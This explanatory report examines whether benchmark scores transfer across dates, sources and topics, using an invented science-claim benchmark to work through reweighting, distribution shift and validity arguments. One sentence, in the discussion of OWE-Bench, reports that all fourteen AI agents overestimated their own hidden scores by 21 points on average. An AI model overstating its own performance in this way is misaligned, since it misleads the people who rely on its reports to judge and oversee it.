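# Whether benchmark scores transfer across domains: how the dates, sources and topics of a test corpus limit what a result supports

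## What a benchmark score measures, and for which cases

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed test for comparing models. Its items, which may be questions, documents, images or programming tasks, form the evaluation set. A scoring rule marks the model's output on each item, either against a reference answer or by some other test of success, and the score is the average of those marks.

In the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, made it standard to test models on data their builders had not seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that researchers had promised the agency translation and vision systems within months or years and had not delivered them, so it needed a way to tell whether they had made progress. It set narrow problems, released data for building models, and graded the results on separate data. Hardt's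 *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the method as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing anything on the first, and ranking the models on the second. Both sets come from one collection, so the training cases resemble the test cases. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, instead learns mostly from text that nobody collected with the test in mind, and its buyers tend to read the score as a description of a general-purpose tool.

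An invented benchmark helps show what such a score covers. It has 1,000 claims about scientific findings, and the model has to check each one against the paper it concerns.

| Feature | Make-up of the 1,000 invented claims |
| --- | --- |
| Date | 200 from papers of each year, 2017 to 2021 |
| Source | 100 from each of ten journals |
| Topic | 600 biomedical (six journals), 300 physics (three journals), 100 social science (one journal) |

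The table shows the composition of the evaluation set, meaning how its items are distributed across dates, sources and topics. An item's source is where it comes from, which is a journal here but could be a website, a hospital or a code repository in other test sets. A stratum is a group of items that share one of these features, such as the physics claims or the claims from 2019. Model A, also invented, judges 830 of the 1,000 claims correctly and scores 83%.

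### The score as a formula

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting whether an optimized version of a model has lost accuracy, sets out the usual notation. The scoring rule $L$ gives 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. With $M(x_i)$ for the model's output on item $x_i$, and with the reference answer $y_i$ written out, the score on $N$ items is

$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M(x_i), y_i\big).$$

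For Model A the sum is 830 and $N$ is 1,000. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the same formula but average errors instead of successes, so in their terms Model A has an empirical error of 17%.

Every item has the same weight in the sum, which means that every stratum has a weight equal to its share of the items. In terms of the three topics, the score is

$$0.83 = 0.6\,a_{\text{bio}} + 0.3\,a_{\text{phys}} + 0.1\,a_{\text{soc}}.$$

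Different combinations of the three accuracies on the right can give the same total. Model A could have scored 83% by getting all 100 social-science claims wrong and 830 of the other 900 right (about 92%). Claims from 2022 or from chemistry journals have a weight of zero, so the score would be the same however well the model handled them.

### Three quantities under one number

People use "83%" to mean at least three different things. One is the accuracy on the 1,000 claims themselves, which is found by counting the correct answers. A language model's output can vary from run to run, so a second run might give a slightly different figure.

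Another is the accuracy Model A would have on further claims that the same compilers picked by the same procedure. If $P$ stands for the distribution from which they drew the items, this is an average over everything they might have drawn:

$$a_P = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(M(x), y)\big].$$

$P$ depends on the whole selection procedure. If the compilers threw out every claim on which two annotators disagreed, $P$ contains only claims on which they agreed, and $a_P$ does not measure accuracy on the contested claims, which may well be harder. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes these two quantities as benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

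A user usually needs a third number, the accuracy in a deployment setting, which is the stream of cases on which somebody will use the model, with its own mix of dates, sources and topics. For example, a publisher may want to check claims about chemistry papers that appeared this year. If those cases have distribution $Q$, the publisher needs to know $a_Q$, which has the same formula with $Q$ in place of $P$.

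The step from $\hat{a}$ to $a_P$ is the generalization inference, and the step from $a_P$ to $a_Q$ is the extrapolation inference. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, propose that evaluators define the quantity they want to estimate (the "estimand") before they report results, as is done in clinical trials. For a score, that would mean saying whether $\hat{a}$, $a_P$ or $a_Q$ is meant.

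Scores on different sets of cases can differ widely. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks for AI agents, agents can see some cases while they work but are graded on hidden ones. Among models scored both ways, the top three would have scored 64 on the visible cases but scored 48 on the hidden ones. Nine of the tasks drew visible and hidden cases in the same way, and on five of those the visible score was at most 3.1 points higher, about the usual gap between public and private leaderboards on the contest site Kaggle. Other tasks required solutions that work on new machines or in new regions. The 16-point gap does not isolate the effect of a changed mix of cases, because agents could also fit their work too closely to the visible ones. Still, the visible scores would have been a poor guide to the hidden ones. All fourteen models also overestimated their own hidden scores,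 by 21 points on average.

### Where "external validity" comes from

Social scientists faced the same problem with experiments. Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) gave the distinction the form that textbooks repeat. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment, and external validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. Campbell and Stanley thought that an experiment can't be interpreted without internal validity, and that the question of external validity can never be completely answered.

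Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist, broke an experiment into units, treatments, observations and settings. *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference*, a textbook chapter by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, gives a simplified account in which utos stands for the instances on which the researcher collected data, UTOS for the domain the question is about, and *UTOS for units, treatments, variables and settings that nobody observed directly. The chapter sometimes treats time as a further feature, since it can cut across the others. In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) replace "observations" with "outcomes" and add time and mechanisms to the list. They call an inference generalizability if the sample is a subset of the population in question, and transportability if it is not.

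Both distinctions carry over to Model A. Further claims from the same journals and years belong to the domain the sample came from, while this year's chemistry papers lie outside it. The textbook chapter also warns that generalizing a result doesn't always mean applying it more broadly. In its example, a reader wonders whether something similar to a 1980s preschool programme for poor African American children in Memphis would help poor Hispanic children in Dallas tomorrow, who are a different group but not a broader one. A deployment setting can also be narrower than the test. A physics journal needs to know the accuracy on physics claims, but the 83% mostly reflects accuracy on biomedical claims.

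Experimenters apply the terms internal and external validity to effects, the difference a treatment makes, whereas a benchmark score is a level. Machine learning researchers adopted the terms with an adjustment. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation failures. They distinguish a learning problem, which is a particular dataset and metric, from a task, which is an abstract description such as "classify images". Internal validity concerns what happens within one learning problem, such as whether test images also appear in the training data, as 10% of the CIFAR-100 test images did. External validity concerns how the learning problem relates to the task it is meant to represent, and whether progress on one learning problem carries over to related ones. In *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, Liao, Taori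 and Schmidt (2022) still considered the relation between learning problem and task understudied.

### What has to hold before a score supports a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka, who revised their article in August 2026, turn the vocabulary into a procedure. They take it from the argument-based account of validity in educational testing, chiefly the work of Michael Kane. On that account a test is neither valid nor invalid in itself. Validity belongs to an interpretation of its scores, and the interpretation needs premises of its own:

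$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

Here $M(F)$ stands for the measurements on a set of models $F$, $A$ for the additional assumptions, and $I$ for the inference someone wants to draw.

The generalization inference has three conditions. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, a condition that fails if the model trained on the test items. The items must be independent draws from one distribution. And there must be enough of them for the average to settle near its expected value. These conditions are sufficient, but weaker versions can also work. Some reuse of test data is tolerable, for example, though it widens the error bounds and so requires a larger test. Nobody can test the second condition directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat it as a guideline for collecting data and as a strict limit on the population the estimate describes. The invented benchmark probably fails this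 condition as a sample of science, because its hundred claims come from one journal and share editors, subject matter and house style.

In their account, extrapolation requires that scores stay similar across the relevant alternative problems and data distributions, and that scores under one metric be informative about scores under other relevant metrics. What counts as relevant depends on how broad the claim is. Their target is performance on other benchmarks, which is narrower than what a buyer of Model A has in mind. The idea comes from educational testing, where extrapolation is broader. In the framework that *Validation of educational assessments* sets out for medical training, the extrapolation step has to show that a test result reflects real-life performance. This broader sense is the one that fits deployment, where cases seldom come in the form of another benchmark.

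To know that a score is stable across the relevant distributions, one has to measure it on them, or on enough of them to trust the pattern, which leaves little to extrapolate. The condition on similar scores therefore describes well what evidence would settle whether a score transfers, but it is less help to someone who has one score and one new setting and wants to know which differences between the two are likely to make the score misleading.

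The procedure has four steps: define the intended inference, specify the conditions under which it holds, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The cycle can then start again with the narrower inference.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's second case study is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which gave researchers survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict outcomes for the children at age 15, such as school grades and material hardship. Teams submitted 160 models. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average, the best reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. The generalization inference is well supported, because the organisers tested on a survey wave that was not yet public. The broader conclusion that life outcomes are unpredictable has less support. The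 survey concentrated on births to unmarried parents in large US cities, a poorer group than the population at large, and it offered 12,942 features for only 4,242 families, which may be too few families for a model to learn from. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite Zheng and Cheng (2025), who reached 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their forties. The evidence supports the more modest claim that, on the data typically available, predictions of individual outcomes are very likely to be poor, particularly for young and marginalised groups.

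The same test data can also support one claim but not another. When the organisers resampled the test set, the best model for grades changed in more than half the draws. The data therefore cannot reliably show which team won, but they still support the claim that all the teams did badly.

### What a reader might take "83%" to mean

Here are the claims someone might draw from Model A's score, roughly from the narrowest to the widest.

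1. In this run, Model A judged 830 of these 1,000 claims correctly.
2. It would judge about 83% correctly of further claims that the same compilers picked in the same way, from the same ten journals and the same five years.
3. It would reach about 83% on claims from those journals and years in another mix, say half of them physics.
4. It would reach about 83% on claims from other journals in the same three fields.
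5. It would reach about 83% on claims from papers published after 2021.
6. It would reach about 83% on scientific claims of any kind, chemistry and economics included.
7. It understands scientific evidence.
8. A publisher can let it check claims in place of a person.

The order is only rough, because the claims generalize in different ways. Model A might do well on papers from unfamiliar journals and badly on recent papers, or the reverse.

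Counting establishes the narrowest claim, provided the reference answers are right. The claim about further items from the same procedure needs the three generalization conditions. The claims below it on the list need evidence that the 1,000 items may not contain, and collecting more items in the same way does not help. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every emerald examined so far is also "grue", meaning green if first examined before some future date and blue if first examined afterwards. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Model A's 83% is likewise a score on "scientific claims", on "claims from ten particular journals" and on "claims from papers that were at least five years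 old by 2026". Another thousand claims from the same journals and years would narrow the margin of error, but all three descriptions would still fit. Only items that fit some of the descriptions and not others, such as claims from an eleventh journal or a newer paper, can distinguish between them.

The gap is easy to miss when two sets of tasks share a label. In Reynolds's example, a benchmark contains "legal tasks" and a law firm performs "legal tasks", so people mistake the shared label for evidence that the score transfers. The label "scientific claims" would mislead people about Model A in the same way.

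The claim that Model A understands scientific evidence differs in kind because it attributes an ability to the model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report scores as if they were the same as such abilities. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* objects to this, giving the example of mathematics olympiad questions, which don't test common sense, adaptability and much else that the broader ability requires. Freiesleben has since argued in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) that the argument-based account cannot support such claims on its own, and that a word like "reasoning" needs a theory relating it to other abilities and to the tests that are supposed to reveal them. Reynolds accepts that these claims need their own support, but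 points out that even a well-founded one would not tell a firm how a product built on the model performs in the firm's own work.

Freiesleben and Zezulka set separate conditions for decisions, such as letting Model A replace a person. The rule for acting on the score has to reflect what is at stake, treat the relevant groups fairly and avoid harmful side effects on the wider system. Accuracy may not be the right quantity for such a decision. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), an analysis of 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, concludes that benchmark success is often a weak proxy for the human outcomes people wanted from the system.

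Reynolds adds that two steps down the list can each have good evidence and still not connect, because the first may end at a different model, population or outcome from the one where the second begins. For example, a publisher might test Model A on a few hundred of its own claims, with an editor reviewing the model's verdicts. That would be good evidence about the publisher's own setting, but it would replace the 83% rather than extend it, because the publisher's conclusion would no longer depend on the original thousand claims.

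## The conditions under which a score carries over to a different mix of cases

Suppose the publisher's claims fall into the same three topics as the invented benchmark, but in different proportions: 20% biomedicine, 20% physics and 60% social science. Model A's 83% is an average over the wrong mix. If the compilers report the accuracy on each topic, the publisher can calculate a new average, weighting each topic by its share of the publisher's claims.

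### A score is shares times accuracies

The formula that split Model A's 83% into its three topics works for any set of strata, as long as each claim belongs to exactly one of them. Write $p_k$ for the share of stratum $k$ in the evaluation set and $a_k$ for the accuracy on that stratum. Then

$$a_P = \sum_k p_k\,a_k.$$

The deployment setting obeys the same identity, with its own shares $q_k$ and its own accuracies. If the accuracies happen to be the same in both settings, the accuracy in deployment is

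$$a_Q = \sum_k q_k\,a_k,$$

which needs only the accuracies from the test and the shares from deployment. This calculation is reweighting. Survey statisticians call it post-stratification. As *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) explains, they split a population into homogeneous groups, estimate a quantity in each, and average using the true group sizes.

Here are the accuracies of Model A and of a second invented model, B.

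| | Biomedicine | Physics | Social science | Score at the test mix (60/30/10) | Score at the publisher's mix (20/20/60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 50% | 83% | 64% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 75% | 79.5% | 77% |

Model A's new score is 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 64, and Model B's is 16 + 16 + 45 = 77. A leads by 3.5 points on the benchmark and trails by 13 at the publisher, although neither model's accuracy on any topic has changed.

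The gap between two models follows the same rule. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, writes it as the sum over strata of the share times the gap within the stratum. In percentage points, A's lead over B is

$$\Delta_Q = 10\,q_{\text{bio}} + 0\,q_{\text{phys}} - 25\,q_{\text{soc}}.$$

Model A leads only when biomedical claims outnumber social-science claims by more than 2.5 to 1. The share of physics claims doesn't affect the ranking, because the models do equally well on them.

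A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of its parts, so at any mix of these three topics, B's score is between 75% and 80% and A's is between 50% and 90%. B's 79.5% therefore holds to within five points on every such mix, while A's 83% could fall as low as 50%. A reader can't see this difference from the two headline scores alone.

### Four premises

The reweighted score is a good estimate of accuracy in deployment if four things hold:

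1. Every kind of case that comes up in deployment also occurs in the evaluation set (overlap).
2. The model's accuracy within each stratum is the same in both settings.
3. The user knows the deployment mix.
4. The test measures the accuracy in each stratum precisely enough.

The unadjusted 83% carries over only if, in addition, the two mixes match or accuracy is so similar across the types of case that the mix hardly matters.

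Whether overlap, the first premise, holds depends on how finely one draws the strata. With three broad topics, the invented test covers an economics publisher, if economics counts as social science. If the topics are also split by year, the test covers nothing published after 2021. None of the claims the publisher will check next month is in the test, and if they are described in enough detail (a 2026 economics paper, in a journal the compilers didn't use), hardly any has a counterpart there, so one can object that overlap never holds.

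Strata only need to separate cases on which the model's accuracy differs, so a user can ignore the year if accuracy doesn't depend on it. But a broad stratum may group cases that the model handles differently, which makes the premise of equal accuracy within each stratum doubtful. Finer strata make that premise more plausible but make overlap harder to achieve.

Some methods weight each test item individually instead of choosing strata. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fitted one statistical model to the prompts of existing coding benchmarks and another to the prompts of a new one. They weighted each old prompt by how much more probable it was under the new benchmark's model than under the old one, then used the weights to predict the new score without running the new tests. Across nine benchmarks and four sizes of CodeLlama, an older family of coding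 models, the predictions for code correctness were off by 1.1% on average. The method formally assumes overlap, meaning that any prompt that can occur in the new benchmark could also have occurred in the old ones. When this is only barely true, a few prompts get very large weights and dominate the result. Shi and colleagues cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but means it is no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

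The second premise can fail because the accuracy on a stratum is itself an average over a mix of cases. Suppose half of the benchmark's social-science claims concern experiments, where A gets 70% right, and half concern interview studies, where it gets 30% right, for an average of 50%. If four fifths of the publisher's social-science claims concern interview studies, A gets 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38% of them right, and its overall accuracy is about 57%, not 64%. The publisher could not have predicted this from the three-topic table, which doesn't separate the two kinds of study.

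Splitting the stratum solves the problem if somebody has thought of the right split. Otherwise the publisher can test the premise on its own claims, but it may need a large sample. Comparing 100 of its social-science claims with the 100 in the test leaves a margin of error of about 14 points, so the check could easily miss a fall from 50% to 38%. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) builds deployment-weighted scores on this premise and makes it an explicit modelling assumption that the frequency of each type of case may change but the expected results for a given type stay the same. Whether this holds for real models is an empirical question, and the answer differs for changes in dates, sources and topics.

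Ranking two models requires weaker assumptions than estimating their scores. If this year's social-science claims are ten points harder for both models, both reweighted scores are wrong, but the gap between them is still right. For a ranking, the second premise therefore only has to hold for the gaps between the models.

A publisher that hasn't yet deployed a model may have no record of its cases, and any record it builds later may go out of date. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, examined English-language prompts from a collection of a million that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared batches of prompts on a scale where values near 0 mean a large difference. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and prompts from different places averaged 0.05. They also fine-tuned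 one model on prompts from the wrong period, group or place and another on matching prompts. A third model, acting as judge, preferred the second model's answers in 73% of comparisons on average, which the paper reports as a "loss" of 73%. This suggests that prompts vary a good deal, but it doesn't show how many points a benchmark score would lose.

User feedback is a poor substitute for a full record of interactions. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites a deployment in which some types of interaction were more than 28 times as likely as others to appear in the feedback. The raw feedback gave a quality estimate of 34%, compared with 83% after correction.

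A rough idea of the mix is often enough. The score is linear in the shares, so over any range of plausible mixes its highest and lowest values are at the corners of the range. Hait uses this to compare models when the target mix is uncertain, because a model that leads at every corner leads everywhere in between. B leads A whenever social science makes up more than two sevenths of the cases (about 29%), however the rest are divided. A publisher that expects roughly half its cases to be social science can therefore choose B without an exact count.

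The last premise fails most often where the test has few items and the deployment many. If the items in each stratum are independent, the variance of the reweighted score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{a}_Q) = \sum_k \frac{q_k^2\,\sigma_k^2}{n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of items in stratum $k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of a single mark, which equals $a_k(1-a_k)$ for marks of 0 or 1. At the test mix, Model A's score has a standard error of 1.1 points. At the publisher's mix the standard error is 3.0 points, so the 64% comes with a margin of about 6 either way. Almost all of that comes from the 100 social-science claims. Each of them now counts six times as much as it did, and one lucky guess moves the score by 0.6 points. Had the compilers drawn 1,000 claims in the publisher's proportions, the standard error would be 1.4. The reweighted test is about as precise as 216 claims collected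 for the purpose. (In fact it is less precise than that, since the social-science claims all come from one journal and are not independent.)

MMLU, a widely used set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, shows the same effect. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) took the 50 models with the best overall scores and found that 22% of them drop out of the top 50 when only the science and mathematics subjects count, compared with 8% when only the other subjects count. A smaller test would produce most of this change anyway, so it is little evidence that many models are good in general but weak at science. The science and mathematics part has only 3,153 questions, and 14% of the models dropped out when they were ranked on random subsets of that size drawn from all the questions. When whole subjects were drawn at random, 22% dropped out, the same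 share as for science and mathematics.

Adding more items does not correct for lopsided selection. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that estimates for subgroups can be biased unless every unit had a known, nonzero chance of selection. A benchmark builder can meet this condition by sampling at random. It is harder to meet with deployment cases, which often reach a human grader because someone complained.

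### When the test leaves some cases out

Suppose a quarter of the publisher's claims come from law, which the benchmark lacks, and the rest keep the 20/20/60 mix. The 1,000 claims contain no information about law, so each model's accuracy there could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The other three quarters contribute 0.75 × 64 = 48 points to A's overall accuracy and 0.75 × 77 = 57.75 to B's, and law adds between 0 and 25 points to each. A's accuracy therefore lies between 48% and 73%, and B's between about 58% and 83%.

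In general, if $u$ is the share of uncovered cases and $a_c$ is the reweighted score on the covered ones,

$$(1-u)\,a_c \;\le\; a_Q \;\le\; (1-u)\,a_c + u.$$

The interval's width equals the uncovered share of cases. A larger test with the same topics would make the interval's endpoints more precise but would not narrow it.

The two intervals overlap, so they don't determine which model scores higher. Law makes up a quarter of the cases, and the other topics put B 9.75 points ahead in the overall score, so A would have to beat B on law by more than 39 points to lead. The largest gap on any tested topic is 25 points. If the gap on law is no larger, B leads by at least 3.5 points. If instead each model's accuracy on law lies within its range on the tested topics, A scores between 60.5% and 70.5% overall, and B between 76.5% and about 78%.

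Either assumption may be reasonable, but the test provides no evidence for either, and readers can judge them only if the evaluator states them. The interval without assumptions is a useful starting point because it shows how much the conclusion depends on them. If law made up less than about 11.5% of the cases, no assumption would be needed to conclude that B scores higher overall, because its 13-point lead on the covered topics would outweigh even the worst outcome on law.

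### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference in the mix or nature of cases between the test set and the deployment setting. Machine learning researchers usually distinguish three kinds, according to which part of the relation between cases and correct answers changes. The four premises help show which kinds reweighting can correct.

Covariate shift is a change in which cases come up, while the correct answer to any given case stays the same. The publisher's larger share of social science is an example. Reweighting corrects for covariate shift when the test covers the new cases and the strata capture everything that affects accuracy, because the shift then violates none of the premises. It violates the overlap premise when the new cases lie outside the test, as law claims do, and the premise of equal accuracy when the mix changes inside a stratum, as it did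 with the interview studies.

Label shift is a change in how often each answer is correct, while the cases that share an answer look the same as before. Suppose half of the physics claims in the test are supported by the papers they concern, and A judges 95% of those correctly but only 65% of the unsupported ones, which gives its 80%. A fact-checking desk receives mostly dubious claims, of which perhaps a fifth are supported, so A gets 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 65 = 71% right there. This breaks the premise of equal accuracy, because A's accuracy on physics claims is lower at the desk than in the test. Dividing each topic into supported and unsupported claims restores the premise, but the desk then has to know what proportion of its claims are supported, which is what it wanted the model to find out. It can estimate that proportion by checking a sample by hand.

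With concept shift, the correct answer to the same case changes. The benchmark's annotators may have accepted a claim as supported when the paper's abstract stated it, while the publisher also wants the data to support it. Some claims that count as supported under the first standard don't under the second, so the same verdicts from the model are scored differently. Dividing the cases more finely cannot restore the premise of equal accuracy, because the old reference answers are wrong for the new purpose and someone has to label the claims again.

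### Bounds from the distance between two settings

Reweighting requires strata. A body of theory called domain adaptation tries to do without them, by asking how far apart two distributions are and limiting the damage accordingly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, had a training problem in mind: a developer has plenty of labelled data from one domain and wants a classifier for another, with few labels or none. Their central result, in the form that *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives it and with this report's letters for the two distributions, is

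$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The left side is the error of a classifier $h$ in the new setting, and the first term on the right is its error in the old one. The set $\mathcal{H}$ contains all the classifiers under consideration. Any two of them disagree on some fraction of the cases in each setting, and half of the distance $d$ is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest combined error that a single classifier in the set can achieve on both settings.

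Disagreement between two classifiers can be observed without knowing any correct answers, which makes the distance attractive, but the bound is nearly useless for Model A. A language model can recognise a social-science claim, so a set $\mathcal{H}$ rich enough to contain such models also contains two classifiers that disagree only on social-science claims. They disagree on 10% of the benchmark's claims and 60% of the publisher's, so half of $d$ is at least 0.5. Adding A's error of 0.17 gives 0.67 before $\lambda$ is included, so the most the theorem can guarantee is an accuracy of 33%, whereas reweighting gave 64%.

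The bound is so loose because it must hold for every classifier in the set $\mathcal{H}$, including one that fails on exactly the cases that became more common. It doesn't use A's accuracy on each topic, which the benchmark measures. A smaller $\mathcal{H}$ would shrink the distance but also tend to raise $\lambda$, because there would be fewer classifiers to choose from.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that adaptation may fail even when the distance between the inputs is zero, because the last term, $\lambda$, can still be large. The publisher with the stricter standard of support has this problem. Even if its claims were identical to the benchmark's, no classifier could match both sets of reference answers. Computing $\lambda$ requires correct answers from both settings and a search through the whole set of classifiers. *Multi-Source to Multi-Target Decentralized Federated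 Domain Adaptation* (2023) calls this impractical in its own case, where the data cannot be brought together in one place. A publisher that had enough correct answers for its own claims would not need $\lambda$, because it could measure Model A's accuracy on them directly.

*Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes a related distance that is more relevant to rankings. It limits how far the gap between two models can change from one setting to the other, so two models keep their order if the gap between them is larger than the distance. The gap between A and B moved by 16.5 points, from a 3.5-point lead for one to a 13-point lead for the other. The distance would have had to be well below 16.5 points to give any assurance about their order.

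### Transportability

In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2015), the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his colleague Elias Bareinboim use causal inference to approach the problem. They define transportability as a licence to carry a causal effect found by experiment over to a population where only observation is possible. They draw the assumed causes and effects as a diagram and mark where the two populations may differ. A set of algebraic rules then determines whether the effect in the new population can be calculated, and from which measurements. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), Pearl gives an example in which the populations differ only in their age distribution. The effect in the new population is then the average of the effects at each age, reweighted to the new population's ages. In another example the ages are the same, but a measured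 trait that depends on age does so differently in the two places. The effect then carries over unchanged, and reweighting by the trait would introduce an error. Similarly, if the publisher's software applies the label "social science" more freely than the benchmark's compilers did, its 60% reflects a labelling habit, and reweighting to it would introduce an error into a score that needed no adjustment. So whether to reweight depends on why the shares differ, which can't be determined from the shares alone.

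### Reweighting real benchmarks

Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how much the weights matter for language models in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They argued that weighting prompts equally assumes the prompts are a random sample of the cases somebody cares about, which is generally untrue. So they drew 100,000 random sets of prompt weights and recomputed every score on four benchmarks, with eight to fourteen models on each, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 2. On three of the benchmarks, a model's accuracy could move by up to 10%. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models changed places in about half of the weightings. On CNN/Daily Mail, a summarization test, the order of any two models almost never changed.

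When Siska and colleagues weighted benchmark prompts at random, the changes in scores and rankings often reflected sampling error rather than a dependence on the mix of cases. Drawing weights uniformly at random is equivalent to the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard way of estimating sampling error. With ANLI's 1,200 prompts, the highest and lowest of 100,000 such scores for one model should lie about twelve points apart by chance alone. The swapping at the top of ANLI therefore mostly shows that 1,200 prompts were too few to separate two close models. Random weights also don't match any user's cases. Siska and colleagues then grouped prompts on which the same models succeeded and failed, weighted the groups systematically, and saw models move by up to five places. This is a better test of whether rankings depend on the mix, though the groups still don't correspond to anyone's use.

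Later work starts from meaningful weights. Even the ordinary MMLU score depends on a choice of weights. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) objects that some subjects have far more questions than others and so count for more in the total. Counting each subject equally isn't neutral either. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that people encounter gaps in a model's knowledge in proportion to the gaps' size. In its baseline mathematical model, the average error on a benchmark that counts every gap equally is half the average error users experience.

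Hait compared three weightings of MMLU for 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier: equal weight for each subject, weight by number of questions, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The leading model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6%, and all 15 models kept the same order. However, the leader was about ten points ahead of the runner-up under every weighting, and doubling the weight of some subjects is a mild change compared with that of the invented publisher, which multiplied the share of its weakest topic by six.

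Larger differences appear on LMArena, a website (since renamed Arena) where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted about 135,000 of these comparisons, from April to July 2025, by topic. About 30% concerned programming and software, and over 1,000 of the prompts were just greetings. The correlation between a category's ranking and the overall ranking ranged from 0.60, for data processing and analysis, to more than 0.93. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Some of the variation will be noise, because narrow categories have fewer votes. Jung and colleagues also built a tool that lets users pick categories, set their own weights and see how the ranking changes, but it only helps users whose kind of work is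 among the categories.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not use categories. It trains a language model to read a prompt and predict how the competing models would rank on it, so a user can get a leaderboard for a single prompt or for their own set of prompts. The equal-accuracy premise then applies to the trained predictor, which has to be right about prompts unlike those it learned from.

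Weights can also be based on the outcome a user wants. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, used the results of more than 4,000 models on about 21,000 questions to learn a weight for each question, so that the weighted score would rank models in the order of a given preference. They learned the weights on smaller models and tested them on models with over 70 billion parameters. The rank correlation with one measure of helpfulness rose from 0.15 with equal weights to 0.71 with learned weights. For a second measure of helpfulness, it rose only from 0.04 to 0.33.

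The preferences in that experiment came from other AI models trained to imitate human judgments, so the 0.71 is a result about simulated users. The method also needs a lot of data. The naive version used around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, although 20 well-chosen models could have been enough if one had known in advance which to choose. Above all, the method needs a trustworthy ranking of many models by the preference in question, and Gutierrez and colleagues concede that someone who already has such a ranking may not need a new benchmark. The learned weights are mainly useful for models released later, and using them assumes that the questions that predicted the preference for the old models also predict it for the new ones.

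## Dates: how the period a test covers limits what it says about later cases

Most people who look up a benchmark score want to use the model on cases that arose after the test was built, so they have to make an assumption about how its accuracy changes over time. The evidence for that assumption comes from the test's temporal spread, meaning the period its items come from and how many come from each part of it.

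The invented benchmark has 200 claims from each year between 2017 and 2021. Suppose Model A's 830 correct answers split as follows.

| Year of the paper | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 178 | 172 | 166 | 160 | 154 | 830 |
| Score | 89% | 86% | 83% | 80% | 77% | 83% |

A publisher that plans to use Model A on papers from 2026 could expect the pooled score of 83% or the latest year's score of 77%. It could also draw a straight line through the five scores, which falls by 3 points a year and reaches 62% in 2026. If the claims are independent, the slope has a standard error of only about 0.8 points a year, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. But the table doesn't show what causes the decline, and which of the three forecasts is best depends on the cause.

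### The item, the training cutoff and the use

The conclusions a score supports depend on three dates: the date of the item, the model's training cutoff, and the date someone uses the model. Suppose Model A's training cutoff is June 2025. All 1,000 claims in the benchmark then come from before the cutoff, and every claim about a 2026 paper comes from after it. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about the model's accuracy on claims from after the cutoff.

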